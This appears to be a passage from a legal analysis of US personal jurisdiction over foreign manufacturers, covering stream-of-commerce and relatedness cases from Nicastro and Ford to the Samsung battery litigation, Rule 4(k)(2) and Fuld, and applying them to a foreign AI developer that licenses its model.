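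Breyer also thought New Jersey's rule too broad. It might be fair to a large manufacturer, but it would cover an Appalachian potter whose distributor resold one coffee mug to a buyer in Hawaii, or a Kenyan coffee farmer who sold through international distributors. He doubted that Kennedy's standard could handle online business. He asked what targeting means when a company "targets the world by selling products from its Web site", whether it matters if an intermediary such as Amazon receives and fills the orders, and what happens if the company uses pop-up advertisements that it knows people in the forum will see. He left these questions for a case that raised them. A developer that sells subscriptions worldwide at one price directly raises the first question.

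Justice Ginsburg, with Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, would have let Nicastro sue in New Jersey. McIntyre had tried to sell to anyone in the United States, excluding no state. Its president had told the distributor that all it wanted was to "sell our products in the [United] States—and get paid!" New Jersey was an obvious destination, since its recycling plants handled more scrap metal in 2008 than those of any other state. In Ginsburg's view, a company that seeks customers in the whole country seeks them in each state where its distributor makes a sale. She argued that the majority had let manufacturers escape state courts by hiring independent distributors.

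Justice Ginsburg did not think *Asahi* was wrongly decided. Asahi made a component, had little control over where it went, and had not looked for customers in the United States. She called it debatable whether the Court would have protected Asahi from a suit by an injured Californian. Even her opinion, the most favorable to plaintiffs in *Nicastro*, therefore gives less help to someone who sues a parts supplier. A developer that licenses its model to an app maker looks much like a parts supplier.

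### Which opinion controls

Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), when no reasoning attracts five votes on the Supreme Court, lower courts treat as binding the position of the justices who supported the result on the narrowest grounds. The California Court of Appeal applied this rule to *Nicastro* in *L.W. v. Audi AG* (Duarte, 2025) and identified Breyer's concurrence as the controlling opinion.

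Breyer decided that one isolated sale does not create jurisdiction over the manufacturer, even with a nationwide sales effort behind it. Otherwise he followed the earlier decisions, which *Asahi* had left divided. Courts could therefore keep using O'Connor's approach, or Brennan's for products with regular sales in the state.

In a 2025 concurrence in the Texas Supreme Court case *BRP-Rotax GmbH & Co. KG v. Sheema Shaik and Touseef Siddiqui*, Busby sorted the federal appeals courts by the test they use. The First, Fourth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits require additional conduct, the Fifth, Seventh and Eighth follow the pure test, and five others have declined to choose. The Eighth Circuit has changed sides. In 1987 Brennan named it as the only federal appeals court that had expressly adopted a narrow test like O'Connor's, but Busby counts it among the pure-test courts because of a 1994 decision.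 State courts are also divided, and they do not have to follow the federal appeals court for their region, so state and federal judges in the same city may apply different rules.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has the version of the stream-of-commerce test most favorable to plaintiffs. It has held that "mere foreseeability or awareness" is enough if the product reached the state while still in the stream of commerce. It asks whether the defendant expected the product to be "purchased by or used by consumers in the forum state", whereas *World-Wide Volkswagen* mentioned only purchase. Adding use brings the test close to foreseeable use, but the product still has to reach the state through the chain of distribution. In *World-Wide Volkswagen*, the Robinsons' Audi had left that chain when they bought it in New York.

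### Two answers in Texas

The Texas Supreme Court applies O'Connor's test strictly. Sheema Shaik suffered permanent injuries when the light aircraft she was a passenger in lost engine power and crashed at an airport in Addison, Texas. Rotax, an Austrian company, had made the engine and sold it to Kodiak, an independent distributor in the Bahamas whose contract covered the United States, Central America and most of South America. Kodiak sold it to a Florida firm, which sold it to the Texas company that put it in the plane.

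In *BRP-Rotax GmbH & Co. KG v. Sheema Shaik and Touseef Siddiqui* (20 June 2025), Justice Young wrote for the court that a manufacturer must specifically target Texas. Knowing that its products will probably arrive there is not enough, even if the likelihood is "verging on certainty".

The plaintiffs had relied on the distribution contract, a repair center called Texas Rotax, the company's website, and about 150 Rotax engines registered in the state. The court rejected all four. Kodiak had chosen on its own to set up the repair center, and Rotax apparently would not have minded if every engine had gone to Brazil, Panama or South Dakota. The website was in English, but English is used in much of aviation worldwide, and nobody could buy an engine on the site. Someone in Texas may have downloaded an engine manual from it, but anyone in the world could have done so. Third parties had registered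 the engines, and the plaintiffs had proved no sale to anyone in Texas except the sale of the engine in the crash.

The plaintiffs also argued that Rotax could have excluded Texas, just as it had forbidden its distributors to ship to Iraq, Iran and North Korea. The court rejected this argument because obeying international sanctions does not mean a company has chosen to do business everywhere else. An AI developer that blocks users in a few countries could cite this passage, but it would help less if the developer also held accounts for Texas customers, since Rotax had no direct dealings with anyone there.

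On the same day, the Supreme Court of Texas applied the same rule to a South Korean maker of car parts in *Hyundam Industrial Company, Ltd. v. Paul Swacina*. According to TCJL, a Texas advocacy group that follows civil litigation, Hyundam sold 99% of its pumps to another South Korean company, which made fuel tanks for Hyundai vehicles. The court dismissed the case against Hyundam. The decision is a very close precedent in favor of a foreign developer that licenses a model to a foreign app maker.

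In his concurrence, Busby agreed that Texas precedent required the court to dismiss Rotax, but he thought that a federal court in Texas "surely could" have heard the same case. *Specific Jurisdiction Is Confusing* (2025), a post on the legal blog 600 Camp, notes that a month earlier a Fifth Circuit panel had held a battery manufacturer, Samsung, subject to jurisdiction in Texas. Busby urged the U.S. Supreme Court to reconsider its whole approach. He also asked why foreign companies have due process protection at all. The Court has held that foreign citizens outside the country have no constitutional rights, yet in personal-jurisdiction cases it has assumed, without giving a reason, that foreign companies can rely on due process. Busby took no position on the question. If the Court dropped the assumption, foreign developers would lose the constitutional basis for the purposeful-availment defense.

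A case over a Chinese drone supports Busby's prediction. In *Bishop et al v. SZ DJI Technology Co., LTD., et al*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, a Texas family sued the companies that design and manufacture DJI drones after one flew into their son's face. He had seven operations and was left legally blind in his right eye. The companies said they worked only in China, left distribution to other firms, and had taken no affirmative action toward Texas. The judge answered that Fifth Circuit law requires no such action. The DJI website directed customers to about 580 stores in Texas, so the companies could foresee sales there.

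DJI might have lost under O'Connor's test too. Customers in Texas could buy from its website, where it was also looking for more retailers in Dallas. DJI staff had spoken at events in Austin, and the company had held an industry conference in Dallas. The ruling therefore states the legal rule clearly but doesn't show how it applies to a supplier that merely knows where its product goes. DJI's reasonableness argument failed as well. The judge found no special burden on a company that had filed a patent suit in a Texas federal court in 2023, and this time the plaintiffs were local people with a serious injury.

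### Audi returns to the Supreme Court

In August 2020, a mother in Roseville, California, got out of her running Audi Q7 in the garage. She later alleged that she had put it in park. The car rolled back and trapped her hand. She told her young daughter to get into the driver's seat and shift into drive, and the car surged forward and crushed her son against the wall. The family sued Audi AG, the German manufacturer, arguing that the car should have had features to stop it from rolling away.

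Audi AG builds its cars in Germany and sells them there to Volkswagen Group of America, a separate company that imports them, markets them and supplies the dealers. The trial court dismissed Audi AG because the only admissible evidence of its business in California was a Santa Monica dealer's sale of this one car. On 15 January 2025 the Court of Appeal reversed. In Duarte, the court found a regular flow of Audis into California, where Audi acknowledged there were many dealerships. The importer had agreed to act as sales agent throughout the United States, including California, and the use of such an agent was one of O'Connor's examples of additional conduct. Audi AG therefore lost under every test, so the court did not have to choose among them.

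One judge dissented in *L.W. v. Audi AG* (2025), finding the evidence in the record insufficient. A legal blog post called the two opinions a model exam answer "that goes both ways".

The California court said that Audi would pass O'Connor's test and the Texas court said that Rotax would fail it, but they understood the test differently. Audi and Rotax had each given a distributor a large territory and let it decide where to sell. The California court treated a sales agent for the whole country as a sales agent for California. The Texas court looked for evidence that Rotax had targeted Texas more than the rest of Kodiak's territory. Sales volume may explain some of the difference. More than 224,000 Audis went to the United States in 2019, while the plaintiffs in the Rotax case could prove only one Texas sale, and the Texas court remarked that the stream-of-commerce theory needs "a stream,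 not a dribble". But its insistence on specific targeting suggests that volume alone would not have changed its decision.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Audi AG's lawyers, Parrish, Vargas and colleagues (2025), asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the case. They argued that the 1980 dictum had caused nearly half a century of confusion, and that foreign companies often use independent American distributors to stay out of distant courts. Gupta Wessler (2025) replied for the family that it made no sense to use this case to choose between two tests when Audi had lost under the stricter one. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported Audi, wanted the Court to abandon the stream-of-commerce theory. According to WLF's *Audi AG v. L.W* (2026), the foundation proposed in its brief that courts have jurisdiction only where a company "knowingly causes" the distribution of its product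 to the state.

On 20 January 2026 the Court declined to hear the case. *Justices Won't Hear Audi, VW Bid To Limit Calif. Jurisdiction* (Chiem, 2026) reports that it turned away a similar petition from Volkswagen AG the same day. A refusal sets no precedent and doesn't decide who was right. It means that fewer than four of the nine justices voted to take the case. The California ruling still binds trial courts in California, but courts in other states don't have to follow it.

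### A licensed model in Ohio

Suppose Company A licenses its model to an app maker in Portugal. The app maker runs the model on its own computers, builds it into a medication app and sells subscriptions around the world. It pays Company A a share of the revenue and sends it quarterly sales reports, which show about 20,000 subscribers in Ohio year after year. Company A has done nothing else that concerns Ohio. An Ohio subscriber follows the app's advice, takes a dangerous dose and is hospitalized. She sues Company A in Ohio.

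| Test | What matters | Who wins on jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan | Company A knows that the app sells regularly in Ohio | The subscriber |
| Fifth Circuit | Company A could foresee sales or use in Ohio through the chain of distribution | The subscriber |
| Stevens | Sales are large and steady, and the product can cause serious harm | Probably the subscriber |
| Breyer | There is a regular flow of sales, but he never said whether that is enough by itself | Uncertain |
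| Ginsburg | Company A supplied a component and did not itself seek American customers | Probably Company A |
| O'Connor | Company A did nothing directed at Ohio | Company A |
| Kennedy | Company A expected Ohio sales but did not target the state | Company A |
| Texas Supreme Court | Company A did not single out the forum, however certain it was of sales there | Company A |

The uncertainty under Breyer's opinion matters most because his opinion controls. In Duarte, the court read it to require additional efforts only where a plaintiff cannot show regular sales, which would favor the subscriber. But the same California court had ruled in 2013 for a Canadian supplier whose component reached the state inside another company's product, because the supplier had not directed its conduct there. Company A could argue that it is more like that supplier than like Audi, whose distributor sold Audi's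 own cars.

In a real Ohio case, the answer might depend on whether the subscriber sued in state or federal court. Busby lists the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, among the courts that require additional conduct, so a federal judge there would probably dismiss the claims against Company A. The subscriber could still sue the app maker, which sold to her directly and has thousands of other customers in the state.

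Small changes in the facts would alter these results. If only one person in Ohio had subscribed, Breyer's opinion would clearly protect Company A, and Brennan would probably have called the sale an eddy, outside the regular flow of commerce. If Company A had adapted the model to Ohio's prescription rules, or regularly advised the app's customers there, the subscriber could win even under O'Connor's test. The comparison with a valve would also be weaker if the app sent each question to Company A's computers, because Company A would then be answering people in Ohio directly.

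If the subscriber settles with the app maker, and the app maker then asks the Ohio court to make Company A reimburse it, Company A should win under all of these tests. The dispute would be between two foreign companies over a contract they made abroad, and *Asahi*'s reasonableness ruling would protect Company A even if its contacts with Ohio were sufficient.

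## Products that reach users the maker did not approve

Company A approved the use of its model in the medication app that reached the Ohio subscriber. Other makers face lawsuits over goods bought from shops they had tried to stop from selling them. Such a maker often admits that it does business in the state on purpose but disputes relatedness, the link between that business and the claim. Courts have read this requirement so differently that one battery company must defend lawsuits in Minnesota, but not in Indiana, over very similar injuries.

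### Two used Fords

Markkaya Gullett died when the 1996 Ford Explorer she was driving crashed on a Montana highway. Adam Bandemer was severely injured in a Minnesota crash while riding in a friend's 1994 Ford Crown Victoria. Gullett's representative sued Ford in Montana, and Bandemer sued Ford in Minnesota.

Neither car was made or first sold there. Oldham (2025) traced their histories in *James Ethridge v. Samsung SDI Company, Limited*, a later case about batteries. Ford designed the Explorer in Michigan and built it in Kentucky, and its first buyer was in Washington State. The Crown Victoria was built in Ontario and first sold in North Dakota. Its fifth owner, the father of Bandemer's friend, registered it in Minnesota.

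Ford did not deny that it did business in both states. It advertised there, had dozens of dealerships in each, and sold the same models, including more than 2,000 of the 1994 Crown Victorias in Minnesota. But these two cars had reached the states through private resales and moves, not through that business, and Ford argued that a state's courts could not hear the claim unless the company had designed, built or first sold the particular car there.

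All eight justices who took part ruled against Ford in *Ford Motor Company v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, read the two parts of the usual formula, "arise out of or relate to", as alternatives. A claim "arises out of" a company's business in the state if that business caused the injury. The words after the "or", she wrote, contemplate "that some relationships will support jurisdiction without a causal showing". The Court had never required strict causation in its earlier decisions, and the stream-of-commerce passage in *World-Wide Volkswagen* had already suggested it was unnecessary.

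Ford had advertised its vehicles, including these models, in both states through billboards, television and direct mail, and its dealers repaired them there. In return for the benefits of that market, it owed the states cars that were safe to drive on their roads, and it had clear notice that a resident might sue if one failed. Kagan added that the result would have been the same if the injured person had only recently moved to the state.

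Private owners had taken the two Fords across state lines, much as the Robinsons had taken their Audi. But Ford sold the same models throughout Montana and Minnesota, while the New York dealer did no business in Oklahoma. Once a company deliberately sells a product in a state, how one particular item got there matters much less.

Kagan said this "does not mean anything goes", because the phrase "relate to" has "real limits", but she described those limits only roughly. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb* (2017), the Court had barred people from other states from suing in California over the drug Plavix, which they had neither bought nor taken there. According to the ABA Journal's *Kagan cites Ford's 'truckload of contacts' with plaintiffs' home states*, she described those plaintiffs as forum-shopping. She also left open what would happen if Ford had marketed the models only in another state or region.

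Justice Alito agreed that Ford should lose but worried about the "potentially boundless reach" of the phrase "relate to". The majority had said the phrase has limits, but without some indication of what they are, he wrote, "I doubt that the lower courts will find that observation terribly helpful." Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, also complained that the majority had not told judges what the limits were. Lower courts were soon trying to find them in cases about exploding batteries.

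### One battery in three states

An 18650 cell is a rechargeable lithium-ion battery 18 millimeters wide and 65 millimeters long. It looks like an AA battery but stores more energy. Several companies make the cells, and manufacturers combine them into packs for laptops and power tools. A circuit board in the pack guards against thermal runaway, a cycle of rising heat that can end in an explosion. People who use e-cigarettes sometimes buy the cells loose and carry them in their pockets, without the circuit board.

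Samsung SDI, a South Korean company, says it sells its 18650 cells only to industrial customers and has never approved them for e-cigarettes. Loose Samsung cells have still turned up in American vape shops and online, and courts could not establish how they got there. According to Judge Oldham, this has led to a large number of arguments about jurisdiction.

Bryan Myers bought a loose Samsung battery cell at an e-cigarette store in Vincennes, Indiana. It exploded in the pocket of his stepson, whom the court calls B.D., and the boy spent three weeks in hospital and needed a skin graft. A federal judge first let the suit against Samsung proceed, then dismissed it after an appeals court ordered more evidence about the company's contacts with the state.

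That evidence showed that Samsung required companies that wanted the cells to apply, explain how they would use them, and acknowledge that nobody should use them outside a pack. Samsung refused applicants with ties to the e-cigarette industry.

The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of *B.D. v. Samsung SDI Co., Ltd*, usually known as *Myers*, in July 2025. The court distinguished two streams of commerce. In the "end-product" stream, Samsung sold cells to companies such as Dell, HP and Black & Decker, expecting their products to reach Indiana. That was purposeful availment under the pure stream-of-commerce test, which the Seventh Circuit uses. In the "derivative-product" stream, third parties sold loose cells against Samsung's wishes. The court held that there was a "disconnect" that defeated relatedness, because Samsung's deliberate contacts were all in the first stream and B.D.'s injury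 came from the second.

To explain why *Ford* did not control, the judges imagined that Ford sold Explorers only to police departments and that an ordinary driver somehow acquired and crashed one. They doubted that the driver could sue Ford in the state based on the police sales. They said B.D. would have had a better argument if the cell had exploded inside a laptop battery pack, because it would then have reached him through the stream of commerce that Samsung had deliberately used.

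B.D. argued that the unauthorized purchase of the cell might help Samsung at trial, where misuse of a product can be a defense, but was irrelevant to jurisdiction. The judges replied that their ruling depended on how his stepfather had bought the cell, not on how B.D. used it. A court also has to establish its power over a defendant before it considers any defense. The judges thought B.D.'s reading of *Ford* would let any injured resident sue any company with some contact in the state, which would come close to general jurisdiction.

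James Ethridge bought a Samsung 18650 battery cell on Amazon in October 2018 from a seller based in Wyoming, apparently to power an e-cigarette. Thirteen months later, it exploded in his pocket in League City, Texas. Unlike B.D., he could show that Samsung shipped 18650 cells directly to Texas. Some went to a Black & Decker factory that built them into power-tool packs, and others went to HP and Dell service centers as samples or for laptop repairs.

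In May 2025 a divided panel of the Fifth Circuit held that Ethridge could sue Samsung in Texas. Oldham, writing for the majority, admitted that interpreting a decision on which the justices disagreed was "a perilous project". He read *Ford* as a test of "same product plus in-state injury". Under this test, a resident who uses a product and is hurt by it in their state can sue the company there if it sells more than a trivial amount of the same product in that state.

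In December the panel withdrew that opinion and ruled for Samsung. *Myers*, issued in the meantime, had made the judges aware of Samsung's customer vetting, which Samsung's own lawyers had mentioned in only one sentence of a long footnote. Oldham noted that judges are not expected to search the record for evidence, but the panel had done so and found an uncited paragraph in a company declaration. The paragraph described the application process, the refusal of buyers connected with e-cigarettes, and safety warnings on the website and packaging.

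The panel now held that Samsung had "affirmatively limited its contacts to approved manufacturers in Texas", and that Ethridge had not connected his injury to those contacts. It called *Myers* "materially indistinguishable" without addressing the fact that Samsung shipped cells to Texas but none to Indiana. It also declined to say whether a company needs precautions like Samsung's to avoid this kind of suit. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Ethridge may sue again if he finds better evidence.

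Shawn Peters bought a Samsung battery cell from a Minnesota vape store in late 2019. It exploded in his pocket on 7 January 2020 as he arrived at work. Samsung's engineer swore that the company's only contacts with Minnesota were sales of sealed battery packs to three manufacturers there, Toro, Tennant and Polaris, whose products include garden tools, floor cleaners and golf carts.

Samsung had filled only nine orders for them since 2017, but the packs contained about 2.9 million cells of the type that burned Peters. The supply contracts specified Minnesota law and courts, and one with Toro named the county where Peters later sued. Samsung also accepted in that contract that buyers might resell the goods "for personal, family, or household use". Peters also had evidence that Samsung had known since 2016 that vapers were using its cells. Samsung's internal investigations had confirmed that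 genuine cells were on sale in American vape shops and on Amazon.

In October 2025 the Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled for Peters in *Shawn Peters v. Samsung SDI Co., Ltd*. Bratvold (2025) accepted that no evidence showed that Samsung's sales in Minnesota had led to Peters's injury, but she thought Samsung was repeating the causal argument that had failed in *Ford*. Samsung had a substantial presence in the state, had anticipated that people would resell its cells to consumers, and had agreed to Minnesota law and courts for its sales there.

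The ruling has limited authority despite its strong facts. At this stage the court had to take Peters's evidence as true and resolve close calls in favor of jurisdiction. Its opinion is nonprecedential, so other Minnesota courts need not follow it. The court also relied on the Fifth Circuit's May opinion, which the Fifth Circuit withdrew two months later. On 31 December the Minnesota Supreme Court nevertheless declined to review the case.

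### Why similar facts gave opposite results

| | Indiana (*Myers*) | Texas (*Ethridge*) | Minnesota (*Peters*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the loose cell | Vape shop in the state | Wyoming seller on Amazon | Vape shop in the state |
| Samsung's own shipments into the state | None | Cells for Black & Decker, HP and Dell | About 2.9 million cells |
| Evidence of customer vetting | Detailed | One paragraph, found by the judges | None, according to Peters's lawyers |
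| Contracts choosing the state's law | None | None | Yes |
| Jurisdiction over Samsung | No | Yes, then no | Yes |

In *Respondent's Brief in Opposition*, Peters's lawyers, Coyle, Bentley and colleagues (2026), argued that the courts were applying the same legal test to different evidence. Courts had found jurisdiction over a battery maker when it had shipped the type of cell at issue into the state or signed supply contracts with companies there. In a Michigan case, the Sixth Circuit relied on LG Chem's shipments, including a sample of 100 cells and 50,277 pounds of battery packs, and on a contract governed by Michigan law. In a Hawaii case that LG Chem won, the company had shipped large solar batteries to the state, not 18650 cells.

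This explains many of the results but not all. Coyle and colleagues conceded that *Ethridge* did not fit. A California appeals court also ruled for LG Chem in 2022, although the company had sold 18650 cells directly to three electric-vehicle businesses in the state. Both cases included evidence that the manufacturer had tried to stop resale. LG Chem's California customers had signed promises not to resell the cells to individuals. Some judges evidently give such precautions as much weight as shipments.

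Other courts think precautions make no difference. In *LG Chem America v. Morgan* (2023), the Texas Supreme Court held that a company that sells a product in Texas cannot avoid a suit there over that product just because the injured person was outside its target market. The facts of the plaintiff's case do not have to match the company's expectations about where its product would go. The Sixth Circuit took much the same view, as did the Minnesota court, which feared that judges would otherwise have to divide each state into a potentially infinite number of markets.

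Samsung's lawyers, Rubinstein, Emch and colleagues (2026), replied that this confuses two steps. A court looks at the whole state when it asks whether the company deliberately did business there, but to decide relatedness it must compare the claim with particular parts of that business. This is a good answer, since a test that ignored which sales the claim concerned would have hardly any limits. But it doesn't settle the matter, because in *Ford* the Court made that comparison by model of car, and Samsung did sell this model of cell in Minnesota.

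The outcome therefore depends on whether a loose cell is the same product as a cell in a pack. Judge Jones, who had dissented from the Fifth Circuit's May ruling, thought they were different products, and *Myers* adopted her reasoning. A pack has a casing and a circuit board that make the cells safer. The Minnesota court considered the 18650 cell the same product in both forms. *Ford* does not resolve this question, because nobody had altered the Explorer or the Crown Victoria in a way that mattered to the case.

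The courts also treated Samsung's knowledge differently. In Minnesota, Samsung's internal investigations helped to show that it could expect consumers to use its cells. The Seventh Circuit did not discuss those investigations and said that Samsung had no "clear notice" that it might have to answer for injuries from loose cells. Yet the first step of the Seventh Circuit's own test depends on what the maker knew. If evidence showed that Samsung knew Indiana vape shops were selling its cells, the court would have to decide whether knowing about unapproved sales is enough or whether the maker must also have wanted them.

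### What the Supreme Court left standing

Both losing parties asked the Supreme Court to review their cases. Ethridge's lawyers, Gupta and Taylor (2026), asked whether a company that regularly sells a product in a state can avoid a suit "solely because" it tried to limit who bought the product and how they used it. Samsung supported review of Ethridge's case even though it had won that case, and wanted the Court to hear it together with *Peters*. Only Peters objected, partly because much of the evidence in his case was under seal.

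The Court denied both petitions on 29 June 2026 (Mealey's, *High Court Denies 2 Petitions In Exploding Vape Cases Against Battery Makers*, 2026). As with Audi, the denials set no precedent. Samsung must keep defending Peters's claim in Minnesota, while Ethridge's case remains dismissed. The Fifth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits still disagree with the Sixth, and state courts are also divided.

In the aircraft-engine case, Texas's highest court was stricter than the Fifth Circuit about whether a foreign manufacturer had targeted Texas. On relatedness, however, its *Morgan* ruling is much more favorable to an injured buyer than the Fifth Circuit's final *Ethridge* ruling. Ethridge had filed in a Texas state court, but the defendants moved the case to federal court.

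A buyer can often prevent such a move by also suing a local seller. Samsung's lawyers called this an invitation to forum shopping, but the reasons for suing a seller are not always tactical. Peters sued two vape stores. The owner of one had seen a video of a loose battery catching fire in somebody's pocket, and the store had later begun handing out battery-safety cards. The trial judge kept both stores in the case because Peters had evidence that they knew about the danger.

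The local seller may also end up paying damages when the court has no jurisdiction over the manufacturer. Minnesota law usually releases an innocent seller from a strict-liability claim (one that doesn't require proof of carelessness) once the seller identifies the manufacturer, but the buyer can revive the claim if the manufacturer is beyond the court's jurisdiction. The trial judge therefore had to rule on Samsung's objection to jurisdiction before deciding whether to release the stores.

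### A proposed rule for "jailbroken" products

The Washington Legal Foundation wanted the Court to use *Peters* to supply the missing limits. In *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, Andrews and Morgan (2026) kept the knowing-distribution condition from the foundation's Audi brief and added a second condition for product-liability cases, that the injury must arise from the product's intended use. They called the loose cells "jailbroken", a word usually applied to phones whose owners have removed the manufacturer's software restrictions.

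In their car examples, if Ford sold Pintos in Minnesota and they exploded in ordinary driving, the victims could sue Ford there. If another firm converted a safe car to run on a dangerous fuel and it exploded, the victims could sue that firm but not the carmaker, at least outside the carmaker's home state. A manufacturer that secretly cooperated with people who misused its product could still be sued, because deliberately ignoring the obvious would count as knowledge.

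The main argument for the rule is predictability. Samsung had sold only to established manufacturers and for particular purposes, but it still had to defend itself in Minnesota. Andrews and Morgan thought it could have avoided this only by leaving the state. They also argued that unpredictable lawsuits would discourage suppliers in friendly countries such as South Korea, when the United States wants to buy more from those countries and less from China. Samsung's lawyers warned that American firms could face the same broad rule abroad, because some countries let their courts treat foreign companies as those companies' home courts would treat outsiders.

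Coyle and colleagues answered that nobody had proved any jailbreaking. A cell is physically the same inside or outside a pack, and its purpose in both cases is to power something. Samsung had offered no evidence that the cells in its packs were inaccessible. They also argued that Peters would win under the foundation's rule, because Samsung had knowingly shipped cells to Minnesota and agreed in writing that buyers could resell them for household use.

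The last point is their weakest, because the resale clause covers a garden tool with a battery inside as naturally as a loose cell, and Samsung's lawyers described it as standard wording on a customer's order form. Samsung also kept shipping after its investigations, which is better evidence, but this shows that the company expected vapers to use its cells, not that it intended them to.

Their broader objection, which is harder to answer, is that the foundation's rule would let a state make a foreign manufacturer responsible for misuse it could reasonably foresee, but would keep the state's courts from hearing the resulting claims. Minnesota and many other states hold manufacturers responsible for such misuse as well as for intended use. A buyer would also have trouble finding out what use a manufacturer intended, because the evidence is often in private contracts. Judges would have to examine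 much of the product dispute before deciding whether they had power to hear it.

The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Product Use Restrictions as a Bar to Personal Jurisdiction* criticizes *Myers* and the final *Ethridge* ruling on similar grounds. Justices have often said that a company may avoid a state's courts by keeping its goods out of that state. Samsung restricted how customers could use its cells, but not where they could sell the finished products. The post suggests that such a restriction is better understood as a defense to liability. Otherwise a manufacturer could adopt a formal policy against a dangerous use and avoid American courts entirely when someone ignored it, even if the buyer had never heard of the policy.

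*Myers* answers part of this, since a court without power over Samsung cannot make the company wait until trial to raise that objection. But the judges did not suggest any American court where B.D. could sue Samsung. The Robinsons could at least have sued their Audi dealer in New York.

### Questions for makers whose products others alter

Courts disagreed about whether a cell removed from a pack was still the same product, even though removal changes nothing inside the cell. A maker would have a stronger argument that a product is no longer its own if a third party rebuilt it or gave it a new function. Courts have not said how much alteration is enough, or whether it matters that the original maker's design made the alteration easy.

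It is also unclear how hard a maker has to try to keep its product from the wrong users. Samsung screened its customers and turned some away, which goes further than a contractual prohibition, and the Fifth Circuit declined to decide whether less would be enough. A maker that discovers widespread violations and changes nothing is in a worse position, at least in Minnesota, where Samsung's continued shipments counted against it.

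Foreseeable use can therefore matter more at the second step than at the first, where it is not enough by itself under *World-Wide Volkswagen*. If a company deliberately sells the same product in the state, its knowledge of unapproved uses may help connect those sales to an injury caused by one of those uses.

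## One state or the whole United States, and what regulators add

Samsung won in Indiana and lost in Minnesota partly because each court counted only what the company had done in that court's state. This can help a foreign developer with a modest American business. Suppose Company A has 6,000 paying customers in the United States, spread in proportion to population, and aims no advertising at any state. About 210 of them live in Ohio and 11 in Vermont. A Vermont judge could easily decide that eleven subscriptions are too weak a connection, and judges in most other states might agree, even though Company A earns money from thousands of Americans every month.

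A state attorney general who sues a foreign developer under state law cannot count its customers in other states to establish jurisdiction, but a plaintiff with a federal claim sometimes can. Justice Kennedy wrote in *Nicastro* that a foreign company might have enough contact with the country for jurisdiction without having enough with any one state.

### Rule 4(k)(2), condition by condition

Under Rule 4(k)(1)(A), a federal court can usually hear a case against an out-of-state defendant only if the courts of the state where it sits could. In *Omni Capital v. Rudolf Wolff* (1987), a federal court in Louisiana had no power over a London broker in a case about federal commodities law, because neither that law nor Louisiana's allowed anyone to serve the broker with the court papers. The U.S. Supreme Court suggested that Congress or federal rulemakers could close this gap, and Rule 4(k)(2) did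 so in 1993.

In *Rodriguez v. Imperial Brands, PLC*, an Eleventh Circuit decision, Judge Newsom (2026) quotes the rule and calls it the "national long-arm statute". Once the plaintiff has served the defendant, the court has jurisdiction if the case meets three conditions.

The claim must arise under federal law. A deception case under the FTC Act qualifies, as does a copyright claim like Disney's against the Chinese developer MiniMax. A negligence claim or a case under a state's consumer law doesn't, even if a federal court hears it.

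The defendant must also not be "subject to jurisdiction in any state's courts of general jurisdiction". "General jurisdiction" has a different meaning here, where it describes ordinary state trial courts that hear all kinds of cases. The rule does not apply if any state's courts could hear this claim against this defendant, on any basis.

Taken literally, that condition would make a plaintiff prove that none of the fifty states has jurisdiction. To avoid this, the Seventh Circuit in 2001 shifted the burden to the defendant, who can block the rule by naming a state where the suit could go ahead. If the defendant names none, the court may use the rule. Several other appeals courts have adopted this approach. The First Circuit had earlier asked the plaintiff to certify that, as far as it knew, no state had jurisdiction. In 2012 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, added that a defendant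 cannot avoid the rule by consenting, after the plaintiff has sued, to jurisdiction in a state that previously had none over it.

Under these rulings, Company A helps the plaintiff satisfy the second condition if it tells a federal judge that it has no meaningful tie to any state. If it names California instead, it concedes that it can be sued there.

Finally, jurisdiction must be consistent with the Constitution and federal law. Until 2025, most courts took this to require purposeful availment, relatedness and reasonableness, with the whole country as the forum. IP Update's *Jurisdiction Affirmed* describes a trademark case in which Jekyll Island, which has a Georgia water park called Summer Waves, sued Polygroup Macau for registering nearly identical American trademarks. The trial court thought the link between Polygroup's American activities and the claim was too weak. The Eleventh Circuit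 considered Polygroup's contacts with the United States as a whole and disagreed.

Counting a company's contacts with the whole United States instead of one state enlarged the forum but did not relax the test. In *Rodriguez*, the first judge to consider the foreign companies' objection recommended dismissal because the plaintiffs relied on websites that anyone could see, and being visible nationwide was no better than being visible in one state. A developer that merely foresaw American users would also have won on that reasoning. The Supreme Court changed the test in 2025.

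### What *Fuld* decided

The Constitution has two due process clauses with almost identical wording. The Fourteenth Amendment's clause binds the states, and all the cases about cars, valves and batteries apply it. The Fifth Amendment's clause binds the federal government. The Supreme Court had repeatedly declined to say whether both clauses put the same limits on courts.

The Supreme Court finally answered this question in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025). Americans injured in attacks in Israel, and relatives of those killed, had sued the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority in New York in 2004 under a federal law that lets victims of international terrorism claim damages. In 2015 a jury awarded them $218.5 million, which the law tripled to $655.5 million. A year later the Second Circuit threw out the award, holding that the trial court had no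 power over the defendants because the attacks had not been "expressly aimed at the United States".

Congress responded with new laws, and the 2019 version reached the Supreme Court. It names the two organizations and treats them as having consented to such suits if they pay people imprisoned for attacks that hurt or killed Americans, pay the families of attackers who died, or carry on certain activities on American soil. The Second Circuit held the law unconstitutional because the listed conduct would not have met the ordinary test.

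All nine justices voted to uphold it. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for seven, explained that the limits on state courts protect defendants from unfairness and keep states from intruding on one another. The second concern does not arise when the federal government acts, because it alone has authority over the whole nation and in foreign affairs. The Court therefore declined "to import the Fourteenth Amendment minimum contacts standard into the Fifth Amendment", which allows "a more flexible jurisdictional inquiry".

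The opinion does not define that inquiry. The victims argued that the Fifth Amendment sets no territorial limit. The federal government supported the victims but asked the Court not to go that far, partly because other countries might retaliate by calling Americans into their courts on equally broad theories. The Court agreed to leave the question open and upheld this law because it tied jurisdiction to conduct closely related to the United States and to important foreign policy concerns.

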